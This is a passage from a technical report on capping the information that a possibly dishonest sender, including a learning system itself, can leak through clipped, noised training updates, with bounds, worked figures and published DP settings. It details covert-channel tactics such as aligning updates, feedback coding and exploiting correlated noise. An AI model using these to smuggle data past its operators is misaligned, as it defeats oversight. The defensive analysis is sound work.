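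Sources also scale the noise differently. Van Dijk and Nguyen write C for the clipping norm and give the noise a standard deviation of 2Cσ. They include the 2 because they compare batches in which one example replaces another. Opacus, a software package for private training, draws batches of random size, so the comparison is between batches with and without an example. The 2 is unnecessary there if the observer does not learn the batch size. Van Dijk and Nguyen's σ = 1 means z = 2 in the capacity formula, so the limit for one clipped vector is 0.18 bits rather than the 0.72 bits at z = 1.

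### Clipping the whole update

An operator can avoid the factor of m by clipping once, after all the local training. Van Dijk, Nguyen and colleagues call this batch clipping in *Generalizing DP-SGD with Shuffling and Batch Clipping*. It also lets a machine take many steps in a row with any optimiser and clip the total. Clipping each example separately doesn't allow this, because the privacy proof requires the machine to compute every gradient in the batch at the same parameter values, so that no clipped gradient influences another. In the paper's simulations, batch clipping reached accuracy comparable to per-example clipping and used memory more efficiently.

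Their general scheme covers both methods. The machine runs m separate computations, clips each result and adds them up. A sender who controls k of the computations faces an effective multiplier of z/k, so only a scheme with m = 1 guarantees the full z against a sender who controls all m.

Clipping by layer causes a smaller discrepancy. *Gradient-Leakage Resilient Federated Learning* (Wei, Liu and colleagues, 2021) describes an algorithm that clips each of a network's M layers to length C. The whole update can then be up to √M·C long, so a network with 100 layers has an effective noise multiplier of z/10. At z = 1, the limit is 72 bits per round.

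Privacy researchers face the same problem when one person contributes many records. *Correlated Noise Mechanisms for Differentially Private Learning* (2025) notes that protecting single examples may not protect a user whose examples resemble one another. *Differentially Private Mixing of Public Datasets Improves Private Learning* (2026) addresses this for Enron emails by averaging each user's gradients and clipping the average.

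The alternative is to clip each record and add enough noise to cover all of a user's records. *Mind the Privacy Unit!* (2024) compared the two methods for fine-tuning language models. At ε = 0.5, clipping per user gave a perplexity (a measure of prediction error) of 35.08, against 35.28 for clipping per record. Clipping per record was easier to add to existing software, but its results depended more on the choice of clipping norm.

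### One update or a sum of many

Suppose n machines each clip their update to length S and add independent noise with standard deviation zS, and a server sums the results. The noise multiplier is z for an observer who sees one machine's export. If the observer sees only the sum, the noise from all n machines hides each update. The standard deviation of independent noise grows with the square root of the number of sources, so z_eff for a single sender is √n·z, and the limit falls to 0.72/(n z²) bits.

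The server can instead add noise once, to the sum. The same total noise gives the same protection against people who see only the published result, but the server receives the raw updates. Wei and colleagues also point out that noise added at the server does not protect against somebody who reads the update on the client.

Secure aggregation hides individual updates from the server. *The Distributed Discrete Gaussian Mechanism for Federated Learning with Secure Aggregation* (Kairouz, Liu and Steinke, 2021) describes a common form, in which the machines agree on random masks that add to zero. Each machine adds its mask to its update in modular arithmetic, where numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock. Each masked update looks completely random, but the masks cancel in the sum.

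Yi, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *The Capacity of Information-Theoretic Secure Aggregation in Federated Learning*, define this security exactly. The server and up to T users who collude with it must learn nothing about the other users' updates beyond what follows from the sum and the colluders' own updates. Formally, given the sum and the colluders' own updates, the mutual information between the users' updates and everything else the colluders see must be zero. The definition assumes that everyone follows the protocol, including those who try to learn other users' updates.

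Secure aggregation adds no lasting noise, so the information the exact sum can carry is still limited only by its file size. Kairouz and colleagues therefore combine it with noise added by every machine. They note that one machine's noise is typically too weak to protect its own update, but that the total is strong enough. In their experiments, the method was nearly as accurate as adding noise centrally, while using less than 16 bits per value.

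The table assumes a model with 3.62 billion parameters, 1,000 machines, and noise with a standard deviation of S in the sum. Each machine therefore adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.032 S in the first two columns of figures. "File size" means that no noise limits the sender.

| What the observer sees | Machines add noise outside the senders' control (bits) | Machines add noise, but senders control their own (bits) | Server adds noise to the sum (bits) |
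|---|---|---|---|
| One machine's update | 721 | File size | File size |
| The noised sum, one sender | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| The noised sum, 10 senders together | 72 | 73 | 72 |
| The noised sum, 500 senders together | 180,000 | 361,000 | 180,000 |
| The noised sum, all 1,000 senders together | 721,000 | File size | 721,000 |

Senders who act together can align their updates, so k updates can add up to length kS, and the limit rises with k². If they also control their own noise, only the other n − k machines' noise counts, and z_eff becomes √(n − k)·z/k. Kairouz and colleagues also count only honest machines' noise, since the n in their privacy theorem is the number of trustworthy clients. Machines that drop out add no noise either, so an operator should base the noise on the smallest number of honest machines that might take part in a round.

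Summing helps only if the observer never sees the separate updates. If a robot's update is transported on a drive, anyone who can read the drive sees that update with only that robot's noise added.

### Conditions to check

A system can be insecure even if its formula is correct. In *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees*, published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, Near, Darais and Lefkovitz (2025) warn of "privacy hazards", common mistakes in putting the mathematics into practice. For the capacity bound, an operator should check the following conditions.

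The clipping and noising happen outside the sender's control, so if the sender might be the training program or the learning system itself, a separate component that neither can alter has to do both. Privacy methods for honest clients often don't meet this condition. For example, Wei and colleagues propose that each client clip every example's gradient and add noise to it during local training, and they assume that clients follow the rules. This protects the clients' data but doesn't limit what a dishonest client can send.

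The noise is added after the sender can no longer change the update. If noise is added during training, later steps can depend on it, and the formula's assumption that signal and noise are independent fails.

Nobody outside the noising component can predict the noise. Kairouz and colleagues criticise earlier designs in which all clients generated the same noise from a shared secret seed, because a single curious client could then break everyone's privacy. The noise also has to be fresh for every export. (Some training methods deliberately correlate it between rounds, which needs its own analysis.)

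Software usually stretches a short random seed into a long stream of numbers that only look random. The capacity bound then holds only against observers who lack the computing power to break the generator. According to Kalinin and Pagh (2026), in *Dithered Gaussian Mechanism for Randomness-Efficient Differential Privacy*, training the language model VaultGemma 1B privately required quadrillions of Gaussian draws and petabytes of randomness. Good generators take time to produce that much.

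The clipping norm and the noise level do not depend on the current raw update. Noise strength is visible in a large export, so a setting that varied with the update would itself carry information. Van Dijk and Nguyen recommend using a differentially private method to lower the clipping norm as training converges. A schedule that is fixed in advance or uses only earlier exports also meets the condition.

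Every outgoing field passes through the same step. In van Dijk and Nguyen's system, the client sends two counters that identify the round along with its update, and the robot-control study described earlier exported a count of samples. A field sent without noise can add as many bits as it contains, so a 32-bit counter could add 32 bits, about 44 times the limit for the whole update at z = 1. The noising component can fill in such fields itself or leave them out. File names, file sizes and the time of export also count as fields.

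### How close to Gaussian the noise must be

No computer produces exactly Gaussian noise. *Sharp moment-entropy inequalities and capacity bounds for symmetric log-concave distributions* (Madiman, Nayar and Tkocz, 2018) restates Shannon's result that, among noise distributions with the same variance, the Gaussian gives a sender with limited average power the lowest capacity. Any other noise with that variance can raise the capacity by at most its Kullback-Leibler divergence from a Gaussian with the same mean and variance. For uniform noise, that limit is 0.254 bits per coordinate.

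That allowance adds up over independent coordinates. For the robot model with 3.62 billion parameters, uniform noise would add about 920 million bits to the bound. To keep the total allowance below a hundredth of a bit, the divergence per coordinate must be below three trillionths of a bit. A statistical test would need hundreds of billions of samples to detect a difference this small, so the operator needs a proof about the sampler as well as a test of its output.

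Ordinary floating-point noise fails this condition because it can take only finitely many values, so its divergence from a continuous Gaussian is infinite. According to *Optimal Pure Differentially Private Sparse Histograms in Deterministic Linear Time* (2025), Mironov found in 2012 that when standard software adds Laplace noise, rounding leaves gaps among the possible outputs, and these gaps can reveal which input produced an output. Jin and colleagues demonstrated similar attacks on Gaussian noise in 2022.

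If one update can produce an output that pure noise cannot, the divergence in the proof is infinite and the proof gives no cap. The figure of 0.72/z² is then no longer guaranteed, though this does not mean that a sender can convey unlimited information. Kalinin and Pagh list several privacy libraries with countermeasures, including a secure mode in Opacus, but say that these do not remove the mismatch between continuous mathematics and finite precision.

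The discrete Gaussian avoids the mismatch. It takes only whole-number values, with the probability of k proportional to exp(−k²/(2σ²)). Kairouz and colleagues state that shifting it by a whole number gives exactly the same divergence as shifting a continuous Gaussian with the same σ. The divergence proof therefore still gives the limit of 0.72/z_eff² bits when every coordinate of the update is a whole number of grid steps.

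When many machines each add discrete Gaussian noise, the total is not exactly a discrete Gaussian. Kairouz and colleagues bound the difference with a correction for each coordinate, which is unnecessary when only one machine adds noise. For 1,000 machines and 3.62 billion parameters, the corrections total about 10⁻²⁸ nats if each machine's noise has a standard deviation of three grid steps. If the standard deviation is one grid step, they total about two million nats, which makes the guarantee useless.

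Discrete noise does not solve every implementation problem (*Empirical Analysis of Randomness Quality in Differential Privacy Mechanisms*, 2026). *Revisiting Continuous Noise Sampling for Multi-Party Differential Privacy* (2026) cites work that found timing leaks in samplers for both discrete and floating-point Gaussian noise. An operator can meet the timing part of the condition on outgoing fields by releasing exports at fixed times.

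### Rounding before and after the noise

By the data-processing inequality, rounding an update after adding the noise cannot raise the bound, since an observer with the unrounded export could do the same rounding. The same is true of compression, modular reduction and dropping small coordinates, as long as these steps use only the noised values and information independent of the update. Rounding does not correct for a flawed noise sampler, because the bound still depends on the noise actually added.

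Kalinin and Pagh build their mechanism on this fact. In theory, it adds continuous Gaussian noise and rounds each coordinate to a grid with a random offset, which can be public. In practice, the software never generates the continuous noise. For each coordinate, it works out the probability that the noised value would round to each grid point and draws a grid point directly. If the grid spacing is ξ, the update's coordinate is x and the noise has standard deviation σ, the probability of grid point g is

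Φ((g + ξ/2 − x)/σ) − Φ((g − ξ/2 − x)/σ).

The result has the same distribution as a rounded Gaussian export, so it keeps the Gaussian capacity bound. Only drawing the grid point needs secret randomness, and the amount needed can be independent of the noise level. In Kalinin and Pagh's training experiments, cryptographically secure noise of this kind increased the running time by about 3% to 7%.

Rounding before adding the noise, by contrast, can make the clipped update longer. The discrete Gaussian requires this order because it works only on updates already on the grid. Rounding each coordinate to the nearest point on a grid with spacing h can increase the length from S to S + h√d/2. Rounding up or down at random avoids bias, but the length can then reach S + h√d. Kairouz and colleagues reduce this increase by repeating the random rounding until the vector is short enough.

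The table below shows the effect on the bound for a million parameters, a grid spacing of a thousandth of S and z = 1. The last row assumes that each rounding attempt succeeds at least 99% of the time.

| Rounding | Greatest length | Limit (bits per round) |
|---|---|---|
| After the noise | S | 0.72 |
| Before the noise, to the nearest point | 1.5 S | 1.62 |
| Before the noise, at random | 2 S | 2.89 |
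| Before the noise, at random, repeated until short enough | 1.12 S | 0.90 |

The growth depends on h√d, so a larger model needs a finer grid. An operator who rounds first should use the maximum length after rounding as L, or increase the noise in proportion to that length.

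## Adding up information over many rounds

If every round has fresh, independent noise, T rounds can carry at most T times as much information as one round can. The total is at most T/(2z²) nats, or about 0.72·T/z² bits. At z = 1, a thousand rounds can carry at most about 721 bits, enough for about 90 characters of plain text. At z = 0.1, the limit is about 72,100 bits, or 9,000 characters. These limits still hold if the sender sees each export before choosing the next update, but they can be far too low if the noise in one round depends on the noise in another.

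### The chain rule

Let W stand for everything that the sender might reveal, and let Y₁ to Y_T be the exports. The chain rule splits the total information into one term per round:

I(W; Y₁, …, Y_T) = the sum over t of I(W; Y_t | Y₁, …, Y_{t−1}).

Each term is the information that round t adds for an observer who already has the earlier exports. It equals

h(Y_t | earlier exports) − h(Y_t | earlier exports and W).

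Knowing the earlier exports cannot raise the entropy of Y_t, so the first part is at most h(Y_t). As in the one-round proof, an observer who also knew the clipped update X_t would be uncertain only about the noise Z_t. This noise is independent of everything that came before, so its entropy is still h(Z_t), and the second part is at least h(Z_t). The whole term is therefore at most h(Y_t) − h(Z_t), which the one-round formula bounds. MIT OpenCourseWare uses the same argument to show that the total information depends on the total energy, not on the number of transmissions that share it.

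The total over all rounds is an upper limit, and a sender who repeats the same short message stays well below it. Sending the same bit a thousand times conveys at most one bit, although the repetition makes the observer more certain of its value.

Each export with separate noise counts as one round. If 50 robots share a secret and each exports 20 updates, an observer who collects them all has 1,000 rounds. If a technician loses a drive and the robot exports the same update again with new noise, that adds a round, but copying the exported file does not, because the copy has the same noise.

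### A lifetime budget

An operator can choose a budget of B bits for a machine's whole life and work out how many exports it allows:

T ≤ 1.386 · z² · B.

With a budget of 100 bits, the machine can make 138 exports at a noise multiplier of z = 1, or 3,465 at z = 5. If the operator knows the number of exports T in advance, the minimum noise multiplier for a budget of B bits is z = √(0.7213·T/B).

| Schedule | Exports | z for 10 bits | z for 100 bits | z for 1,000 bits |
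|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekly for one year | 52 | 1.9 | 0.61 | 0.19 |
| Weekly for ten years | 520 | 6.1 | 1.9 | 0.61 |
| Daily for ten years | 3,650 | 16 | 5.1 | 1.6 |

The noise can also change over time, as long as the sum of 0.7213/z² over all rounds stays within the budget. Fifty rounds at z = 1 use 36 bits of a 100-bit budget, which leaves enough for 354 rounds at z = 2. The per-round capacity that Tan and colleagues enforce can be a term in the same sum. An operator who wants to protect a particular password or key should also check the schedule against the guessing bound.

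Fewer exports are better for secrecy. If a robot trains for a month and the operators clip the total change once, the export carries at most 0.72/z² bits, the same limit as for an export after one day. Thirty daily exports together could carry thirty times as much.

Hiding the intermediate exports is less effective. The usual rules for adding up privacy loss assume the observer sees every intermediate model. *An Improved Privacy and Utility Analysis of Differentially Private SGD* (Liang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) points out that this overstates the privacy loss when only the final model is public. It proves that the final model's privacy loss stops growing with the number of steps if the loss function is smooth and training keeps the parameters within a bounded region. Without such a region, a dishonest sender can avoid this limit. T updates in the same direction add up to a length of T·S,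 while the independent noise grows only to √T·zS per coordinate. The sum can therefore carry up to T/(2z²) nats, as much as all the separate exports together.

### A sender who sees the updated model

If the model that a machine receives before the next round contains its own noised update, the sender can compare that update with what it tried to send and work out the noise. Information theorists call this feedback. The worst case for the operator is perfect feedback, in which the sender learns every earlier export exactly. (With many machines in the average, the sender learns less.)

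Shannon proved in 1956 that even perfect feedback does not increase the capacity of a memoryless channel, where the noise in each use is independent of the past. The chain-rule proof above covers this case because it lets X_t depend on the earlier exports in any way. With feedback, the sender can work out what the past noise was, but learns nothing about the noise to come. The sender can correct an earlier error, but the correction uses up part of a later update.

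Feedback can nevertheless greatly reduce the energy needed to send short messages. Polyanskiy and colleagues constructed a feedback scheme that sends a single bit without error using the minimum energy per bit, an average total squared length of 1.39 z²S². A sender without feedback needs 5.41 z²S² to send one bit with 99% reliability.

Kostina, Polyanskiy and Verdú (2015), in *Joint source-channel coding with feedback*, extended the scheme to messages of any length. The sender first compresses the message with a Huffman code, which gives shorter bit strings to likelier messages, and then sends each bit with the single-bit scheme. That scheme has no fixed end, so the sender interleaves the bits. The first bit uses time slots 1, 2, 4, 7 and so on, the second uses 3, 5, 8 and so on, and the sender stays silent in slots assigned to bits the message does not have. Sending a message with an entropy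 of H bits without error takes less than H + 1 bits' worth of energy on average. They proved that no error-free scheme can use less than H bits' worth, so feedback does not allow the sender to exceed the capacity limit here either.

### Whether clipping removes the gain

The energy savings from feedback depend on the limit applying to average energy. Kostina and colleagues limit the mean energy of their feedback codes, taken over all messages and all noise, whereas their codes without feedback must obey the limit every time. A sender with feedback can use less energy when the noise happens to be helpful and more when it is not. Clipping prevents this because no update can be longer than S, so the total squared length over T rounds never exceeds T·S².

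*Binary communication over the Gaussian channel using feedback* (Shepp, Wolf and colleagues, 1969) showed that if the signal's energy may never exceed a fixed level, a sender transmitting one bit can reach the lowest possible error rate without feedback, by sending one of two opposite signals. Over T clipped rounds, the sender therefore can't do better than to send a full-length vector or its opposite every time.

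For longer messages, *Asymptotic Expansions for Gaussian Channels with Feedback under a Peak Power Constraint* (Fong and Tan, 2014) compares the greatest number of messages that a code can distinguish with and without feedback. The logarithm of that number has three main terms, like the earlier formula for ln M: the number of channel uses times the capacity, a reduction for reliability and a small logarithmic term. Feedback changes none of them. The paper's limit applies to the total energy of each message, which is looser than clipping every round, so a clipped sender cannot convey more than a sender under that limit.

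The guessing bound also holds exactly with feedback, although its earlier proof assumed a code fixed in advance. Suppose that every update has length S. Whatever direction the sender chooses after seeing the earlier exports, the new noise along that direction is a fresh Gaussian. Each round therefore adds a Gaussian amount to the weight of evidence for the true message over pure noise, with mean 1/(2z²) and variance 1/z². Neither number depends on the past, so the total after T rounds has the same distribution as without feedback, and the rest of the proof is unchanged. If some updates are shorter than S, one can give the observer an imaginary extra coordinate that makes up the missing length. This can only help the observer, so the bound still holds. (Fong and Tan use a similar device, an extra symbol that brings every message up to full power.)

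Recovering a 128-bit key with 99% probability at z = 1 therefore still takes at least 237 rounds. Feedback may make it easier to get close to that minimum, because it allows simpler codes.

Wyner (1968), in *On the Schalkwijk-Kailath coding scheme with a peak energy constraint*, describes a feedback scheme that limits only average power, not peak power, and whose error probability falls doubly exponentially with transmission time. According to Fong and Tan, Pinsker showed that under a peak limit, feedback cannot make the error probability fall faster than a known single-exponential bound.

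Some of the gain from averaging does not need feedback. *A Tight Upper Bound on the Second-Order Coding Rate* (2017) notes that if only expected power is limited and the code may fail with probability ε, the achievable rate rises from the capacity at power P to the capacity at power P/(1 − ε). For example, a sender who accepts a 10% failure rate can stay silent for a tenth of the messages and use 11% more power for the others. Clipping rules this out too, because a sender who skips a round cannot exceed the norm limit in a later one.

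Averaging can still help if the number of rounds is open-ended. If the sender repeats one bit at z = 1 and the observer stops reading once it is 99% sure, the observer needs between two and three rounds on average, compared with six if the number is fixed beforehand, but it occasionally needs more than six. Polyanskiy and colleagues found that, except for very short messages, a signal to stop is the only feedback a sender needs to approach the minimum energy per bit. An operator should therefore set a maximum number of exports, not just an average.

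### Random participation

In many systems, a server picks a random group of machines for each round and publishes only the noised sum of their updates. If it picks a given sender with probability q, the sender's average squared length is at most q·S². The divergence bound averages over the sender's inputs, and the divergence is zero whenever the server leaves the sender out. The limit therefore falls to

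q/(2z²) nats per round.

With q = 1% and z = 1, this is 0.0072 bits per round, or 7.2 bits over a thousand rounds. The figure holds even if the observer knows which rounds included the sender.

The limit can be much lower if the observer doesn't know. The output then follows a mixture of two distributions, pure noise with probability 1 − q and noise around the sender's update with probability q. Because ln x is at most x − 1, the divergence D(P‖Q) is at most the average of p/q_0 − 1 over outcomes drawn from P, where p is the density of the mixture and q_0 is the density of pure noise. For this mixture, the average works out to at most

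q² · (e^(1/z²) − 1) nats.

With the same q and z, a thousand rounds can carry at most 0.25 bits. The improvement disappears when the noise is weak. At z = 0.1, the exponential is about 10⁴³, so only the first limit is useful, and it allows 721 bits over a thousand rounds. Liang and colleagues find a similar pattern for privacy loss. With a fixed batch size, their general per-step bound is proportional to q, but it becomes proportional to q² if q is at most one fifth and the noise is strong enough.

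Both limits require the server to choose the participants independently of their messages. If a machine can decline an invitation and the list of participants is public, each decision can reveal up to one more bit. For machines that act together, the limit also grows faster than their number. If 100 machines each have a 1% chance of selection, an average of one takes part per round, but sometimes several do and can align their updates. The average squared length of their sum is then up to 1.99 S², so the limit at z = 1 is 1.44 bits per round instead of 0.72.

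### Noise that cancels in later rounds

Training adds up many updates, so the noise adds up too. Some methods reduce the total noise by subtracting part of the earlier noise in later rounds. *Correlated Noise Mechanisms for Differentially Private Learning*, a tutorial by Pillutla and colleagues, covers these methods, including matrix factorization and DP-FTRL (differentially private Follow-the-Regularized-Leader). Google used one of them for what it announced as the first production neural network trained directly on user data with a formal differential privacy guarantee.

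The cancellation helps an observer as well as the training. In the simplest example, the first export has noise Z₁ and the second has noise Z₂ − Z₁, where Z₁ and Z₂ are independent and have standard deviation zS in each coordinate.

| | First export | Second export | Sum of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signal | X₁ | X₂ | X₁ + X₂ |
| Noise | Z₁ | Z₂ − Z₁ | Z₂ |
| Noise variance per coordinate | z²S² | 2z²S² | z²S² |
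| Greatest squared length of the signal | S² | S² | 4S² |

Someone who looked at each round separately would allow 1/(2z²) nats for the first and 1/(4z²) for the second, since the second has twice the noise variance. The total would be 0.75/z² nats. But the observer can add the two exports together and use the sum in place of the second. This loses nothing, because subtracting the first export from the sum recovers the second. The observer now has two signals with independent noises, Z₁ and Z₂, and their combined squared length can be S² + 4S² = 5S². The correct bound is therefore

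5S²/(2z²S²) = 2.5/z² nats.

At z = 1, that is 3.6 bits instead of 1.1. It is 2.5 times the limit for two rounds with independent noise, even though the second export has more noise than an ordinary one. A sender with enough coordinates can approach the bound by exporting the same full-length update twice. The chain-rule proof fails here because the noise in the second round is not independent of the noise in the first.

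### Whitening the noise

The same method works for any number of rounds. Stack the clipped updates as the rows of a matrix X, and the independent noise draws as the rows of a matrix Z. The exports are then

Y = X + C⁻¹Z,

where C⁻¹ describes how the method mixes the draws. Multiplying by C gives CY = CX + Z, which has independent noise again. Engineers call this whitening. Because C is invertible, CY contains exactly the same information as Y. The bound is therefore

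the greatest possible ‖CX‖²/(2z²S²) nats,

where ‖CX‖² is the sum of the squares of all the entries of CX, and each row of X may have any length up to S. A quick upper limit comes from adding the absolute values in each row of C, squaring the totals, adding the squares and dividing by 2z². In the two-round example, the rows of C are (1, 0) and (1, 1), so the calculation is (1² + 2²)/(2z²) = 2.5/z².

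*DP-λCGD* (2026) correlates noise only between neighbouring steps. In its experiments, it improved on DP-SGD and was competitive with methods that correlate noise over many more steps, while using about as much memory as DP-SGD. To see how this affects the capacity, suppose each round has noise Z_t − λZ_{t−1}, where λ is the fraction of the previous draw that the method cancels. If a sender repeats one full-length update, the length of the whitened signal in each round approaches S/(1 − λ). The table gives the resulting long-run limits at z = 1 for a large model.

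| λ | Limit from each round's own variance (bits) | Correct limit (bits) | Correct limit after rescaling (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| 0.5 | 0.58 | 2.9 | 2.2 |
| 0.9 | 0.40 | 72 | 14 |

The last column of the table allows for a common adjustment. Training software usually increases the noise so that an example used in a single round is as well hidden as it would be with independent noise of multiplier z. Such an example involves only one column of C, the matrix that multiplies X, so the software scales the noise by the length of C's longest column. This protects a person whose data appears once, but it is not enough against a sender who takes part in every round, because that sender controls all the columns together.

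With λ = 1, the pattern in the two-round example continues indefinitely, and only the latest noise draw remains in the running total. After a thousand rounds at z = 1, the limits from the separate variances add up to 361 bits, while the whitened bound is about 241 million bits. Repeating part of the previous noise each round instead of subtracting it does not help the operator, because the sender could get the same advantage by alternating between an update and its opposite.

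Feedback can increase the capacity when noise is correlated, because earlier exports help the sender predict the noise to come. The whitened bound still holds with feedback, since it takes the maximum over every sequence of updates that clipping permits. *Correlated Noise Mechanisms for Differentially Private Learning* proves a matching result for privacy. With Gaussian noise, the guarantee is the same whether training reacts to earlier outputs or follows a fixed plan, provided the limit on the combined signal holds for every possible plan. According to the tutorial, this is not true of every kind of noise.

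Correlated noise also creates a storage problem, because the noising component must keep the old draws, or be able to regenerate them, to cancel them later. Anyone who obtains those draws can subtract them from past exports.

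## Bits per round at noise levels in actual use

In published systems that train a shared model on many people's data, the noise limits each contributor to between about 0.02 and 11 bits over all of training. These low limits depend on having many contributors. When researchers trained a speech recogniser with about a thousand simulated users per round, the limit for one user could be 76,400 bits in a single round.

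### Six published settings

McMahan and colleagues trained a next-word predictor on Reddit posts in 2017. Pelikan, Azam and colleagues used public recordings and treated each speaker as a separate user in *Enabling Differentially Private Federated Learning for Speech Recognition* (2023). *Federated Learning of Gboard Language Models with Differential Privacy* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) and *A Hassle-free Algorithm for Private Learning in Practice* (McMahan, Xu and Zhang, 2024) describe production models for Gboard, Google's phone keyboard. *VaultGemma* (2025) presents a language model that Google trained from scratch with differential privacy.

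The bits in the table are arithmetic from the settings in these papers.

| System | d | S | z | Clipped unit | What the observer sees | Bits per round | Rounds | Total bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit next-word model, 2017 | 1.35 million | 15 | 1 | One user's update | Noised averages | 0.72 | 5,000 | 5.9 |
| Speech recogniser, 2023, as trained | 250 million | 0.01 | 0.0031 | One user's update | Noised averages | 76,400 | 2,006 | 4.5 million |
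| Speech recogniser, 2023, projected | 250 million | 0.01 | 0.61 | One user's update | Noised averages | 1.9 | 2,034 | 11 |
| Gboard, British English, 2023 | 2.4 to 4.4 million | 5 | 7 | One device's update | Noised models | 0.17 | 980 | 0.69 |
| Gboard, Brazilian Portuguese, 2024 | 6.4 million | – | 16.1 | One device's update | Noised models | 0.010 | 2,000 | 0.020 |
| VaultGemma, 2025 | 1 billion | – | 0.61 | Gradient of one text sequence | Noised batch gradients | 1.9 | 100,000 | 7.8 |

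"Bits per round" is the limit for one contributor in a round that includes it, and "Total bits" is the limit over all such rounds. For example, the Reddit system picks each of 763,430 users with a probability of 1,250/763,430 per round, so a user takes part in an average of 8.2 of the 5,000 rounds. At 0.72 bits per round, the total is 5.9 bits. In the Gboard rows, the noise is correlated between rounds, so the totals are calculated from the privacy parameter ρ, and the per-round figures are those totals divided by the greatest number of rounds that one device joined. S cancels in the calculation, so rows with no value for S still have valid figures.

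If the observer does not know which rounds included the contributor, the tighter limit for random participation is 0.033 bits for the Reddit model and 0.34 bits for the projected speech recogniser.

### Finding z in a paper

Papers often report the noise on an average instead of the noise multiplier z, because the noise on the average is what affects training. *Generative Models for Effective ML on Private, Decentralized Datasets* (2019) describes the usual procedure. Developers start with a few users per round and look for a clipping norm and a noise level that still give a good model. They then raise the number of users until z is at least 1.

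The Reddit model is a good example of the conversion. McMahan and colleagues report a clipping norm of 15 and noise of 0.012. Their algorithm adds this noise to the average of the users' updates, and it expects 1,250 users per round. One user can move the average by at most

15/1,250 = 0.012.

The noise also has standard deviation 0.012, so z = 0.012/0.012 = 1. The sum gives the same z, since its noise has standard deviation 0.012 × 1,250 = 15, which equals the clipping norm.

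The next table shows what happens to the capacity bound if someone misreads the 0.012.

| What the reader takes 0.012 to be | z | Bits per round |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation of the noise on the average (correct) | 1 | 0.72 |
| Noise multiplier | 0.012 | 5,000 |
| Standard deviation of the noise on the sum | 0.0008 | 749,000 |
| Variance of the noise on the average | 9.1 | 0.0087 |

Mistaking 0.012 for the multiplier makes the bound about 7,000 times too high. An operator might then add far more noise than necessary, but the secret would be safe. Mistaking it for a variance is more dangerous because it makes the bound 83 times too low.

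Mehmood and colleagues give the noise on the sum as the clipping norm times z, so z needs no conversion. *How Does Muon Work in Private Deep Learning?* (2026) and Pelikan and colleagues use a σ that is already divided by the clipping norm and by the number of contributors, so multiplying σ by the number of contributors gives z. In the projected speech system, σ is 3 × 10⁻⁶ and there are 204,800 users per round, so z is 0.6144.

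Changing the quoted noise doesn't change the capacity if the clipping norm changes in proportion. McMahan and colleagues found that, late in training, a clipping norm of 7.9 with noise of 0.0048 worked better than their earlier settings, such as 10 with 0.006. The noise and the clipping norm both fell by a fifth, so z stayed the same.

### Projected crowds and real ones

Some published multipliers describe a larger system than the one the researchers trained. Simulating thousands of users per round takes a lot of computation, so McMahan and colleagues tested whether fewer users would give similar accuracy. They trained one model with 1,250 users per round and another with 100, keeping S at 15 and the noise on the average at 0.012. The accuracy curves were almost identical, so they used 100-user runs to estimate the accuracy of models trained with more users per round.

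With 100 users, one user can move the average by 0.15, so z is 0.08 and the limit is 113 bits per round instead of 0.72. The most accurate private model has noise of 0.003 and a nominal 5,000 users per round, so z is 1. But its accuracy figure comes from a run with 100 users, where z was 0.02 and the limit was about 1,800 bits per round.

The gap is wider for speech recognition. Pelikan and colleagues trained with 1,024 users per round from a population of 34,753. Their private runs used noise multipliers (z) from 0.001 to 0.031, which correspond to limits from 687,000 down to 764 bits per round. They calculated the privacy of a system with 204,800 users per round from a population of 69.5 million, assuming training would go equally well. With the same noise on the averaged update, z is 200 times larger and the limit for one user is 40,000 times smaller.

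Even in the projected system, the 1.9-bit limit applies only to an observer who sees the average. Each user's update receives weak noise of its own before averaging, so someone who saw a single noised update could learn up to about 391,000 bits from it.

Google has tested a similar assumption on real phones. Xu and colleagues compared training with 500 devices per round and z = 0.54 against training with 6,500 devices and z = 7, which put nearly the same noise on the average. On more than three language tasks, the model trained with more devices was about as accurate or slightly better. For the same pattern of participation, the limit for one device is 168 times lower in the larger setup.

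### What z = 7 means for a keyboard

Google's first production model with a formal guarantee was a next-word model for Spanish. *Private Federated Learning in Gboard* (2023) gives its ρ as 0.81, so all its published versions together could reveal at most 1.2 bits about one device. The more than twenty models that Xu and colleagues describe have ρ between 0.2 and 2, which gives limits of about 0.3 to 2.9 bits.

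Over the British English model's training, the correct limit on the total bits from one device is about 12 times higher than the figure calculated from z = 7 alone. That calculation assumes independent noise, which gives a limit of 0.72/49, or 0.015 bits per round. A device joined at most four rounds, so the total would be 0.059 bits.

The reason is tree aggregation, the method Gboard used to correlate its noise. It groups the rounds into blocks of 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, and adds noise with standard deviation 7S to the sum of the updates in each block. The server combines blocks to get a noised total up to any round, using fewer noise draws than there are rounds. But each update appears in many blocks, and the observer can use all of them.

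If nᵢ of a device's rounds fall in block i, the limit is Σnᵢ² / (2 × 7²). For example, a device could join rounds 1, 227, 453 and 679, which respects the minimum gap of 226 rounds.

| Blocks | Contribution to the sum of squares |
|---|---|
| 24 blocks of 1 to 128 rounds, each with one of the first three rounds | 24 |
| Two blocks of 256 rounds, one with two of those rounds and one with a single round | 4 + 1 = 5 |
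| One block of 512 rounds with all three | 9 |
| Nine blocks of 1 to 256 rounds, each with round 679 | 9 |

The sum is 47, and 47/98 is 0.48 nats, or 0.69 bits. This matches the ρ of 0.48 that Xu and colleagues report for the model.

The limit depends on the device joining only four rounds. A timer on each phone enforces the gap between rounds, and Xu and colleagues say that their guarantee covers well-behaved devices. If a tampered phone ignored the timer and joined all 980 rounds, the same calculation would give a limit of about 10,200 bits. To cap what a dishonest sender can transmit, an operator should therefore have the server, or another component outside the sender's control, limit the number of exports.

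The limit does not apply to the server, which adds the noise itself. Google used secure aggregation for two of the models, but the server still receives the sum without noise.

Noise multipliers are not comparable across different methods of correlating noise. McMahan and colleagues (2024) replaced tree aggregation with buffered linear Toeplitz (BLT), a method that gradually cancels earlier noise and needs little memory. Two versions of the Indonesian model had almost equal multipliers, 7 with tree aggregation and 7.379 with BLT, and a device could join five rounds of either. Their ρ values were 0.94 and 0.20, so the limits are 1.4 and 0.29 bits. A Spanish model trained with a third method had a multiplier of only 1.411, but its limit of 0.42 bits was lower than that of the Indonesian model with tree aggregation.

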